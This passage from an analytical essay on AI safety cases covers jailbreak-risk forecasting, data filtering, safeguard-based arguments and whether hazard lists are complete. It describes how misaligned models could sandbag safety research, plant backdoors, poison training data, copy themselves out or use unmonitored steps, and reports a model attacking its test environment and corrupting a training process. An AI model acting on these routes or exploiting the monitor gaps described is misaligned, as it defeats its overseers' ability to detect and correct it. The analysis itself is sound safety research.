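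They then study the queries with the highest probabilities, because these usually account for most of the danger. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, these points should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. After testing 1,000 queries, they can extend the line to estimate the highest score among 100,000.

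Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from up to 90,000. The forecast probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. For example, if each of 50,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will.

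The forecasts depend on future queries coming from the same source as the test queries, which would not be true if attackers adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues also checked their method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. More importantly for the inability argument, the model probably already has the information in most of these cases, and the method forecasts how often the model will reveal it. The method can therefore help judge how well refusals hold up, but it cannot show that the knowledge is absent.

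### Trials with novices

The High threshold in OpenAI's framework concerns how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, and evaluators can study this with a harmless task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial, which recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

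The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The organisers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

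The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that the models did not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, models would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

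Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 laboratory steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

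Tests on a computer have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on various biology questions and coding problems. On one task involving DNA fragments, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The contrast supports the view that how well someone answers biology questions is a poor guide to what they can do in a laboratory. Both groups in the Boston trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows better how to handle cells.

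The trial also suggests that any bottleneck for novices is not quite where the threat model places it. Evaluators have treated hands-on know-how as a major bottleneck, but more than half of the participants with only the internet grew the cells, far more than the organisers had expected. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected.

The null result is weak evidence about later models. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that better models could stop making. Hong and colleagues mention a newer system specialised in biology that already makes fewer of them. They chose the models for their trial partly on the basis of a virology test, and in 2026 Astra got the highest score on that test that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had recorded. Users will also become more skilled, and may have software that automates some of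 the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Some of the findings should last longer. The trial measured how few novices finish without AI help, which gives later trials a baseline. It also showed that people can have access to an expert-level model and still fail to get what they need from it. But this kind of trial is slow. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, and the companies had released two new models before the participants finished. A developer who wanted to rely on this evidence for each new model would have to wait months for it.

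### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from gaining an ability, rather than show that it lacks one, by removing a subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

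Their filter works in two stages. First, it searches every document for terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the unwanted subject. Documents containing at least two of the terms then go to a small classifier, a program trained to separate the unwanted material from ordinary biology. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document the word search flags, about 8% of the total. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

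The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and in one format they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text like what had been removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models treated with the best methods applied after training.

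In absolute terms, this is not much protection. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might require scarcer expertise. How well this would hold off a capable group is unknown.

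More recent work filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal on biology, with no visible loss elsewhere. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of models far larger than these, though the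 trend may not continue at that scale.

Filters will always miss something. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from short French phrases scattered through English documents. They also note that text can contribute to an ability without mentioning the subject. Developers would still have to test a filtered model, but a low score would be more convincing because they would have a reason to expect it.

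Anyone can also put the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a summary of the scientific paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. They point out that if a model can find such a paper by searching, a person can too, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker when the paper is hard to understand, since a novice may need the model to explain it and turn it into a plan.

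Filtering probably works better in some domains than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for general tendencies such as using abusive language. By that reasoning, the ability to carry out cyberattacks would be hard to filter out, because much of what a model needs to find and exploit a flaw is ordinary knowledge of how programs work. A developer could not remove that knowledge without ruining the model's ability to program.

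Filtering requires a partial inventory, because somebody has to describe the unwanted subject well enough for a program to recognise it, as the word list and the classifier's training examples do. This inventory covers only one domain's training data. The developer does not need to list what the finished model knows, and can stay ignorant of everything the model learned from the other 90% or so of the documents. Filtering also depends on the completeness assumption, because nobody can filter out a subject they have not thought of.

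Methods that act on a finished model have held up worse than filtering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes an argument that safety training often adds a suppressive "wrapper" and leaves the abilities underneath intact. Unlearning methods go further by trying to scramble the model's internal handling of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that one of these, called circuit breaking, quickly stopped working after further training on harmless encyclopedia text. Its one advantage over filtering was that it made models worse at using dangerous information in the prompt. Combining the two gave the best protection, but no combination survived an attack that used both retraining and text supplied in the prompt. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the knowledge in their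 largest token-filtered model as in one that had gone through unlearning.

### From "it cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

A developer who can't show that an ability is absent has to argue that nobody will be able to use it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives template wording for both claims. The first is that the system "is not capable of causing serious harm", however anyone modifies or uses it. The second is that the system is capable of such harm but "is restricted from using those capabilities".

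Developers have been moving from claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability to claiming that controls keep it safe. Anthropic made this change for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI made it the same year for an agent built into ChatGPT, both as a precaution in case the systems could help with weapons. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that many of the objections it lists would defeat a safety case based on inability alone. Its own case relies mostly on controls, and it argues that there is good reason to drop the inability part altogether.

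The clearest example is OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level in cyberattack. The evaluators had not yet seen Astra do everything the threshold describes, but its results were too good to show that it fell below the threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for the tests that later confirmed the ability. That was the right response to a failed inability argument, because waiting for proof would have delayed the extra protection by three and a half weeks.

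OpenAI still relies on the inability argument for the Critical level in biology, where Astra fell short on every test. For cyberattacks, OpenAI based the release on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other programs scan for misuse, OpenAI limits who can use the most advanced hacking abilities, and monitors check the model's reasoning and can stop it from acting without authorisation.

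If one safeguard stops 91.5% of skilful attempts, a second stops 99% of the rest, and the two fail independently, then about 850 attempts in a million still succeed. To stop an attacker who can try many times, the safeguards must be far more reliable than they appear in a small test, or the developer must notice the attempts and shut down the account.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it when it was supposed to be solving a hacking exercise. Astra's predecessor tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. In a later note to its system card, OpenAI acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

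Arguing from safeguards also adds the assumption that nobody will steal the model's weights, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* states. A model that lacks an ability still lacks it after being stolen, at least until the thief retrains it. Astra's monitors and access limits work only while the model runs on systems that OpenAI controls, and a thief could probably train away its refusals. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's weights and restricts access to them inside the company.

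## Why hazards missing from the list matter, and how large the gap could be

Even if a developer's tests never missed a listed ability, its safeguards never failed, and nobody could steal the model's weights, the model could still help cause a catastrophe in a way not on the list. How much this matters depends on how much risk lies outside the list, which is far harder to estimate than the risk inside it.

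### The objection, premise by premise

Stated in full, the objection has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer judges a model safe enough to release because, for every danger on its list, the model either falls below the threshold or has adequate safeguards.
2. That judgement is justified only if dangers missing from the list add little risk.
3. A list contains only dangers that somebody has thought of.
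4. A general-purpose model may make serious harm possible in ways that nobody has thought of.
5. Nobody has shown that the risk from those ways is small.

Therefore, good results on every listed danger do not by themselves justify releasing the model.

The description of developers' reasoning is a little unfair, since they also monitor how people use a model after release and can restrict it. But it matches the main reasoning behind decisions such as OpenAI's on Astra. That reasoning needs the completeness assumption because a model's total risk includes the risks from hazards missing from the list. A developer could avoid the assumption by claiming only that the model is safe with respect to the dangers it tested. That claim would be accurate, but it wouldn't settle whether to release the model, because any release also includes the parts that weren't tested.

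A list can cover hazards nobody has thought of if its entries are worded broadly enough, but broad entries are hard to test. The entry "any way of killing more than a thousand people" would cover every mass-casualty hazard, but nobody could write a test for it. As entries become specific enough to test, they leave more out. "Loss of control", one of the EU code's four categories, lies somewhere in between. It covers many routes that nobody has described, but evaluators can test only for particular abilities that might lead to it, so their tests can miss hazards that the category covers.

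The argument depends mostly on its last two premises. Whether models open up routes that people have not considered depends partly on who is looking for them, and whether the resulting risk is small has to be judged from evidence. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a model can be perfectly safe even if nobody has shown that it is.

### Human attackers and systems that may think differently

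In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart say that threat modelling must cover every route to harm that a system could exploit, including routes the evaluators never considered but the system might find and use undetected. For misuse, they say evaluators need to find only the routes that attackers would find.

This concession replaces an impossible search with the task of searching better than attackers do. As with elicitation, evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue, in the developers' favour, that as long as AI systems do not greatly exceed human ability, a capable state may find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to spend heavily on getting help from a model. That changes once a model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper.

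Evaluators are at a disadvantage because they have to find every exploitable route, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose there are 20 such routes and the evaluators have a 95% chance of finding each, independently. Their chance of finding all 20 is only about 36%. But a route they miss does damage only if an attacker finds it. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding each route, the chance that they find at least one the evaluators missed is about 10%.

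Even that figure is probably too high for human attackers, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas. A lone extremist is likely to overlook a route that a team of virologists overlooked. This overlap makes the completeness assumption defensible for misuse. The assumption becomes less reliable when attackers can ask the model for ideas, although evaluators can ask it too.

The overlap may be much weaker between people and an AI system acting on its own. A model learns from far more varied material than any person does, so Barnett and Thiergart expect it to have different strengths. They also point out that evaluators cannot use further training to draw out an ability to exploit a route nobody has imagined, because that training requires examples. A system that can learn new abilities by itself has no fixed set of abilities to test. And if AI systems come to do most AI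 research, human evaluators may not understand the work well enough to know what to test for.

These arguments rest on plausibility, and Barnett and Thiergart do not measure how often models find routes that people had missed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra used two browser flaws that nobody had reported, but these were new instances of a hazard already on the list. Finding a new kind of hazard would be stronger evidence. Today's models also learned largely from text that people wrote, so somebody will already have had many of their ideas. Still, anyone who assumes the list is complete has to justify that assumption, and the claim that a model probably thinks like us is weak support for it.

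The assumption is even harder to justify for future models. Barnett and Thiergart write that to cover them, a developer would need either a comprehensive map of future routes to harm or a robust argument that new models could not use unanticipated ones. They considered this infeasible for autonomous systems. They thought it might become possible for misuse, but that threat modelling for AI was too immature in 2024. They proposed that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety arguments, and have outside experts review them. The published version would leave out anything that might give attackers ideas.

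### Anthropic's case that eight pathways are enough

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the fullest recent attempt to defend the completeness assumption. It covers automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The misalignment section has eight numbered claims, and the seventh is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient".

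In the threat model, an AI system with extensive access inside an organisation acts on its own to exploit or tamper with the organisation's computers or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant hidden weaknesses in code for later misaligned models to use, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep an unauthorised copy running inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

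Anthropic then divides the expected harm from misalignment, after safeguards, into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately put into the model, while the other two terms cover misalignment that arises by itself. Anthropic further divides the risk through the eight pathways into risk from misalignment it already knows about, from unknown misalignment that would show up in a wide range of situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each of these, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

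In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the document, Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities, meaning that they hold by definition however dangerous the models are. They are still useful because they include a separate term for unlisted hazards, which most safety policies leave out. The total cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so even with a perfect argument about the eight pathways, the total risk is at least as large as the risk through other pathways, and Anthropic's overall argument depends on Claim 7.

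Anthropic spends about two pages on Claim 7, compared with about nine on whether models can act covertly and twelve on whether they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its defence, in outline, is that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could play out, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that it has a good case against each. A critic can fairly reply that this shows only that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways.

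A careful search that finds only eight pathways is some evidence that the list is complete, because careful people would probably have found an obvious ninth. But the strength of that evidence depends on how good the searchers are at finding such pathways, and judging that requires some record of their successes and misses. Without one, even thorough searchers can't tell whether they found every pathway or missed half of them.

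Mowshowitz considers working through the eight pathways useful and necessary, but he denies that ruling them out excludes all others. He compares them to a test set in machine learning. Developers keep test data out of training because a system's results on data it has already seen are weak evidence of how it will handle new data. Anthropic knew about the eight pathways when it worked out how to deal with them, so its success against them is weak evidence that it could deal with one it hadn't listed.

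One could run the exercise he has in mind by asking one team to describe pathways and another to design safeguards without seeing them. But a list of eight would be too short to settle much. If the safeguards stopped all eight, the formula for a run of failures in testing would apply again, with *p* as the share of pathways that would get through. Solving (1 − *p*)^8 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.31, so the safeguards could still miss up to 31% of similar pathways. They might miss a larger share of the pathways that no team could think of.

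The definitions also tend to hide hazards that are not on the list. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of its priority pathways. By this definition, misalignment that led to disaster through a ninth pathway would not count as severe. He wants a more general definition and worries that people will come to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter. None of the four headings in Anthropic's section on limitations mentions a missing pathway. They cover the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, that their behaviour changes suddenly with scale, that they recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment is worse than expected.

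Mowshowitz suggests that the list is missing incidental harm. The threat model focuses on models that do damage on purpose and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He argues that the events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in were mostly incidental harm, with a model corrupting part of OpenAI's training process while pursuing something else. Several of the eight pathways seem to him almost cartoonishly villainous by comparison.

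The three main threat models also omit cyberattacks by outsiders. Yet Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The incidents are relevant to the listed pathways, because a model that breaks into outside systems during a test might also misuse its access inside a company. Even so, events outside the core list changed the overall rating, which suggests that the omissions matter.

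External review has so far done little to test Claim 7. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the report. Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. Reviewers working only from a report can check whether its argument holds together, but they are less able to find a route that only someone studying the company's systems would see. METR expects different terms in future.

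### Why a doubtful argument cannot support a tiny risk

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed a similar problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on very unlikely disasters such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the chance that they have made a mistake is usually much larger than one in a billion, and a reader has to take that into account.

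Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw. Experts usually report only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if the argument is sound.

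Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at one in a million. It has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

This is about eleven in a million, of which ten come from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer improved its tests until the argument gave one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to about six. In this example, checking whether the list is complete helps much more than further work on the hazards already listed.

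Even if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe may be unlikely. For example, the developer may have missed only a mild hazard, or one that no attacker ever finds. P(*X* | not *A*) is the risk a reasonable person would estimate after setting the argument aside, and it is hard to estimate precisely. The next table keeps the developer's figure at one in a million and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 |
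|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 in a million | 2 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 2 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 10% | 11 in a million | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |

The total varies by a factor of about 900, although nothing inside the argument has changed. Someone who thinks threat modelling is mature and most missed hazards are minor will end up near the top left, while someone who shares Barnett and Thiergart's view of autonomous systems will end up near the bottom right. The formula shows which two numbers they disagree about, but not who is right. It also makes it hard to believe any very small risk estimate that comes without a discussion of its own chance of error.

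Experience so far is not enough to estimate the missing number. Even if developers had released 100 powerful models without a catastrophe, the rate of catastrophe could still be as high as 3% per release, by the same calculation used for failed attempts in testing. New models also differ from old ones in the ways that matter most.

Adding more safety arguments helps only if they can fail separately. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw, both would be flawed in one case in 10,000, and the total in the example would fall to about 1.1 in a million. But two arguments that start from the same list of hazards both miss whatever it omits. If a developer's tests and safeguards cover the same four dangers, neither is designed for a fifth, however good they are.

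Anthropic made an informal adjustment of this kind. It thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty would justify the higher rating even for someone who accepted every claim, and leans towards "medium" himself. Neither defines these terms strictly, so it is hard to say how far apart their ratings are.

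### Estimating how much nobody has seen

Ecologists and linguists have a way to estimate what a sample has missed. Alan Turing devised it while working on German ciphers in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

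Suppose a developer has records of 40 incidents in which people misused its model. Eighteen were scams, eleven involved stolen passwords, six involved faked pictures and two involved stalking. The other three were each the only incident of their kind, so the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 3/40, or 7.5%.

We can see why this works by removing one of the 40 incidents at random. The chance that the other 39 contain nothing like it is 3/40, because three of the 40 are one-offs. If the next incident is as typical as the one removed, its chance of being new should be about the same.

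The same result follows from algebra. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that any given incident is of kind *i*. After *n* − 1 incidents, kind *i* is still unseen with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1), so the chance that the *n*th incident is of a new kind is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1) over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once among *n* incidents is *n* times that sum. Dividing this expected number by *n* therefore gives the chance that the *n*th incident is of a new kind, and estimating it doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common they are.

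Catastrophic hazards violate nearly every assumption behind this estimate, which requires independent observations from a source that stays the same. AI models change every few months, and so do the people using them. Incidents also come in clusters. The four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, so it is unclear whether they count as four observations or one.

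Attackers make this worse because they choose their methods. When a developer blocks the listed routes, anyone determined to do harm has a reason to try others. The next incident is then more likely to be of a new kind than we would estimate from past records.

The estimate also measures only how often new kinds of hazard turn up, not how severe they are. In the example, the unseen 7.5% might consist entirely of new ways to cheat at homework. A hazard that produces one incident in a million adds almost nothing to the figure, even if that incident would kill thousands. Catastrophic risk depends on rare, severe events, which a count of ordinary incidents is least likely to include.

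Using threat models instead of incidents does not solve the problem. The six safety policies and rules compared earlier include weapons six times, cyberattack five times, loss of control or AI-led research six times, and manipulation three times. No category at this level of grouping appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next entry will be new is 0/20. An estimate of zero is not credible, because their writers read each other's work and followed some of the same rules, and copying removes the one-off entries on which the estimate depends. Dividing the categories more finely would also change the estimate by producing some one-off entries.

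Two teams working separately would provide better evidence. Suppose each lists eight serious pathways and four appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's pathways, so it has probably found about half of all the pathways there are. That makes the total about 16, and since the teams have found 12 between them, about four are missing. If all eight had matched, the estimate would be that none were missing. But teams that think alike will agree too often and so underestimate the gap, and neither team can find a pathway that no person would think of. A long tail of one-off findings, or little overlap between teams, is therefore a good reason to doubt a list, but the opposite result is much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

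### Every technology has unlisted hazards

Defenders of short lists can point out that cars, medicines and mains electricity came into use before anyone could list every way they might do harm. If an incomplete list were enough to forbid a technology, people could never have adopted any of these. Holding a model back can also do unlisted harm, since one of its users might have found a treatment that nobody else will.

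This reply shows that the existence of unlisted hazards is not enough to justify a ban. Anyone who objects to an AI model on these grounds has to explain why its gap is larger or more dangerous than the gap for other things people accept. The reply does not show that the gaps are the same size.

People tolerate gaps in what they know about most products because the harm usually starts small and mostly affects users, and the maker can withdraw the product once somebody notices. This is only partly true of AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or restrict it within hours, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Millions of people may also be using the same model, so a weakness can cause harm in many places at once. Nor does the harm have to be accidental, because attackers will look for new ways to misuse a model, and a misaligned model might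 look for new ways to cause harm by itself.

The comparison is therefore convincing for limited and reversible harms, where developers can learn from what goes wrong, but least convincing for the sudden or irreversible harms the short lists are meant to prevent, because there may be no chance to add the missing hazard afterwards.

### Whether a worry without a name can guide action

A more practical objection is that a developer can't act on the warning that "there may be something we haven't thought of." The warning applies to every model, including ones too weak to do much. It also stays true however long the developer searches, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

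This criticism of the bare objection is right. The premises at the start of this section would be nearly as true of a spelling checker as of Astra, and we can't use them to decide whether to release either. Barnett and Thiergart offer a rule that could settle this: developers of high-risk systems should halt unless their assumptions hold with "very high probability". But they give no figure, and they think nobody can currently justify complete coverage of future routes for autonomous systems. Taken literally, their rule would stop the development of powerful models altogether. Some people would welcome that, but it goes much further than a requirement to list one's assumptions seems to imply.

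Developers can take the gap into account even when they can't name any of the missing hazards, because there are reasons to expect more of them in some models than in others. The gap should be larger for a model that is much more capable than any before it, acts for long periods without supervision, or has public weights. A developer can take more care with such a model, just as an engineer adds a larger safety margin to an unfamiliar design.

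Developers can also use a workable, if imperfect, stopping rule, which is to keep looking until fresh searchers find nothing serious. Mowshowitz describes a small example from Anthropic's report. Someone from METR attacked the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models and found several new weaknesses, none as bad as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Their lower severity is mildly reassuring, but a single outsider finding several suggests that others remain, so a developer following this rule would have kept looking. Mowshowitz was at first inclined to think the result was fine, but changed his mind.

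### Routes that share a bottleneck

The most substantial reply to the objection is that tests and safeguards can cover a hazard that is missing from the list. An attacker using an unlisted pathogen would still have to produce and release it. If a model cannot help produce one pathogen, it may well be unable to help produce another. Tests and safeguards aimed at a step that different attacks share therefore also protect against attacks their designers never imagined.

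Anthropic's argument relies on a bottleneck of this kind. Its Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act against their developers without leaving evidence that monitoring would pick up. If so, this should help against an unlisted ninth pathway as well as the listed eight, provided the ninth also requires secrecy. Anthropic's monitors look for anything that would contribute to a listed pathway, and also for some general warning signs, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task or trying to avoid being observed. Mowshowitz agrees that a strong and general version of Claim 1 would help in many areas, but doesn't think it would provide high assurance.

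The benefit depends on how much of the unlisted risk passes through the bottleneck. In the less favourable of the earlier illustrations, listed hazards carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, which safeguards reduced to 1 in 10,000, and unlisted hazards added 1 in 500. The total fell by only 30%. Now suppose that 80% of the unlisted risk depends on the same steps as the listed hazards, and that the safeguards remove nine tenths of it. The remaining unlisted risk is

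1/500 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.00056

The total then falls by 78%. About three fifths of the remainder comes from the unlisted hazards that avoid the bottleneck, and improving the same safeguards would not reduce that part.

This reply, unlike the other two, gives a reason to think the gap is smaller than it looks. But it assumes that nearly all the routes pass through a few known steps, instead of assuming that the list covers nearly all the routes. The new assumption is easier to defend than the old one for biological attacks, since any weapon that spreads disease has to exist physically and reach people. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because there are many ways into a computer system and no material that every attacker must acquire.

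Whether a model acting on its own needs to conceal what it is doing depends on the kind of harm. Sabotage that has to continue for months probably does require concealment, but accidental harm and harm through open persuasion do not. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic does not monitor steps in which a model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous. He objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade the user, and he would also instruct the monitors to report anything they cannot make sense of.

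## How lists of hazards have fared in AI and in older fields

AI developers have worked from lists of hazards since 2023, long enough to compare some of the lists with what happened next. A developer may have listed a hazard and been ready for it, listed it but expected it later or in a milder form, or not listed it. Some cases are hard to classify because companies keep different lists and a broad heading can cover almost anything.

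### Hazards that arrived roughly on schedule

Help with biological weapons is the clearest case of a hazard that developers anticipated and listed early. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic again acted under uncertainty with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company could not tell with confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It did think the model might save even experts substantial time, so it applied classifiers that scan conversations for dangerous content. The concern has some basis in real use, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious operations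 between December 2025 and August 2026.

Foreseeing the hazard did not guarantee that the safeguards worked. The security blog rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a gap in its classifiers, which it had overlooked for eleven months, and raised its rating of the risk from known weapons as a result.

OpenAI also warned early about cyberattack. In late 2025, the company said that some forthcoming models might reach the High level in its framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Progress was fast, and by the following August OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but it had already set a threshold.

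### The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, adopted in February 2026, set no formal threshold for cyberattack. On February 24, Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over the next few weeks they saw that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning.

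The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the abilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A developer therefore can't prevent this hazard just by leaving hacking exercises out of training.

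How far this departed from expectations depends on the measure. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model and called it a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete tasks for beginners. Anthropic combined scores from hundreds of tests across many subjects into a single index of ability. The index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the company divided the trend. The model's own score is uncertain because few of the tests were still hard enough to measure it precisely.

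OpenAI's list included the hazard, and Anthropic tested for it and gave it a separate chapter in the system card. But Anthropic's formal policy did not specify what to do with the result, so a company following only that list would have had no rule against releasing the model. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software. According to a footnote, this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements.

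Anthropic keeps its list narrow because it wants its risk reports to focus on what it called, in the first report, "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves to qualify, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. According to rud.is, cyberattacks account for more of the changes in the August 2026 risk report than any other subject.

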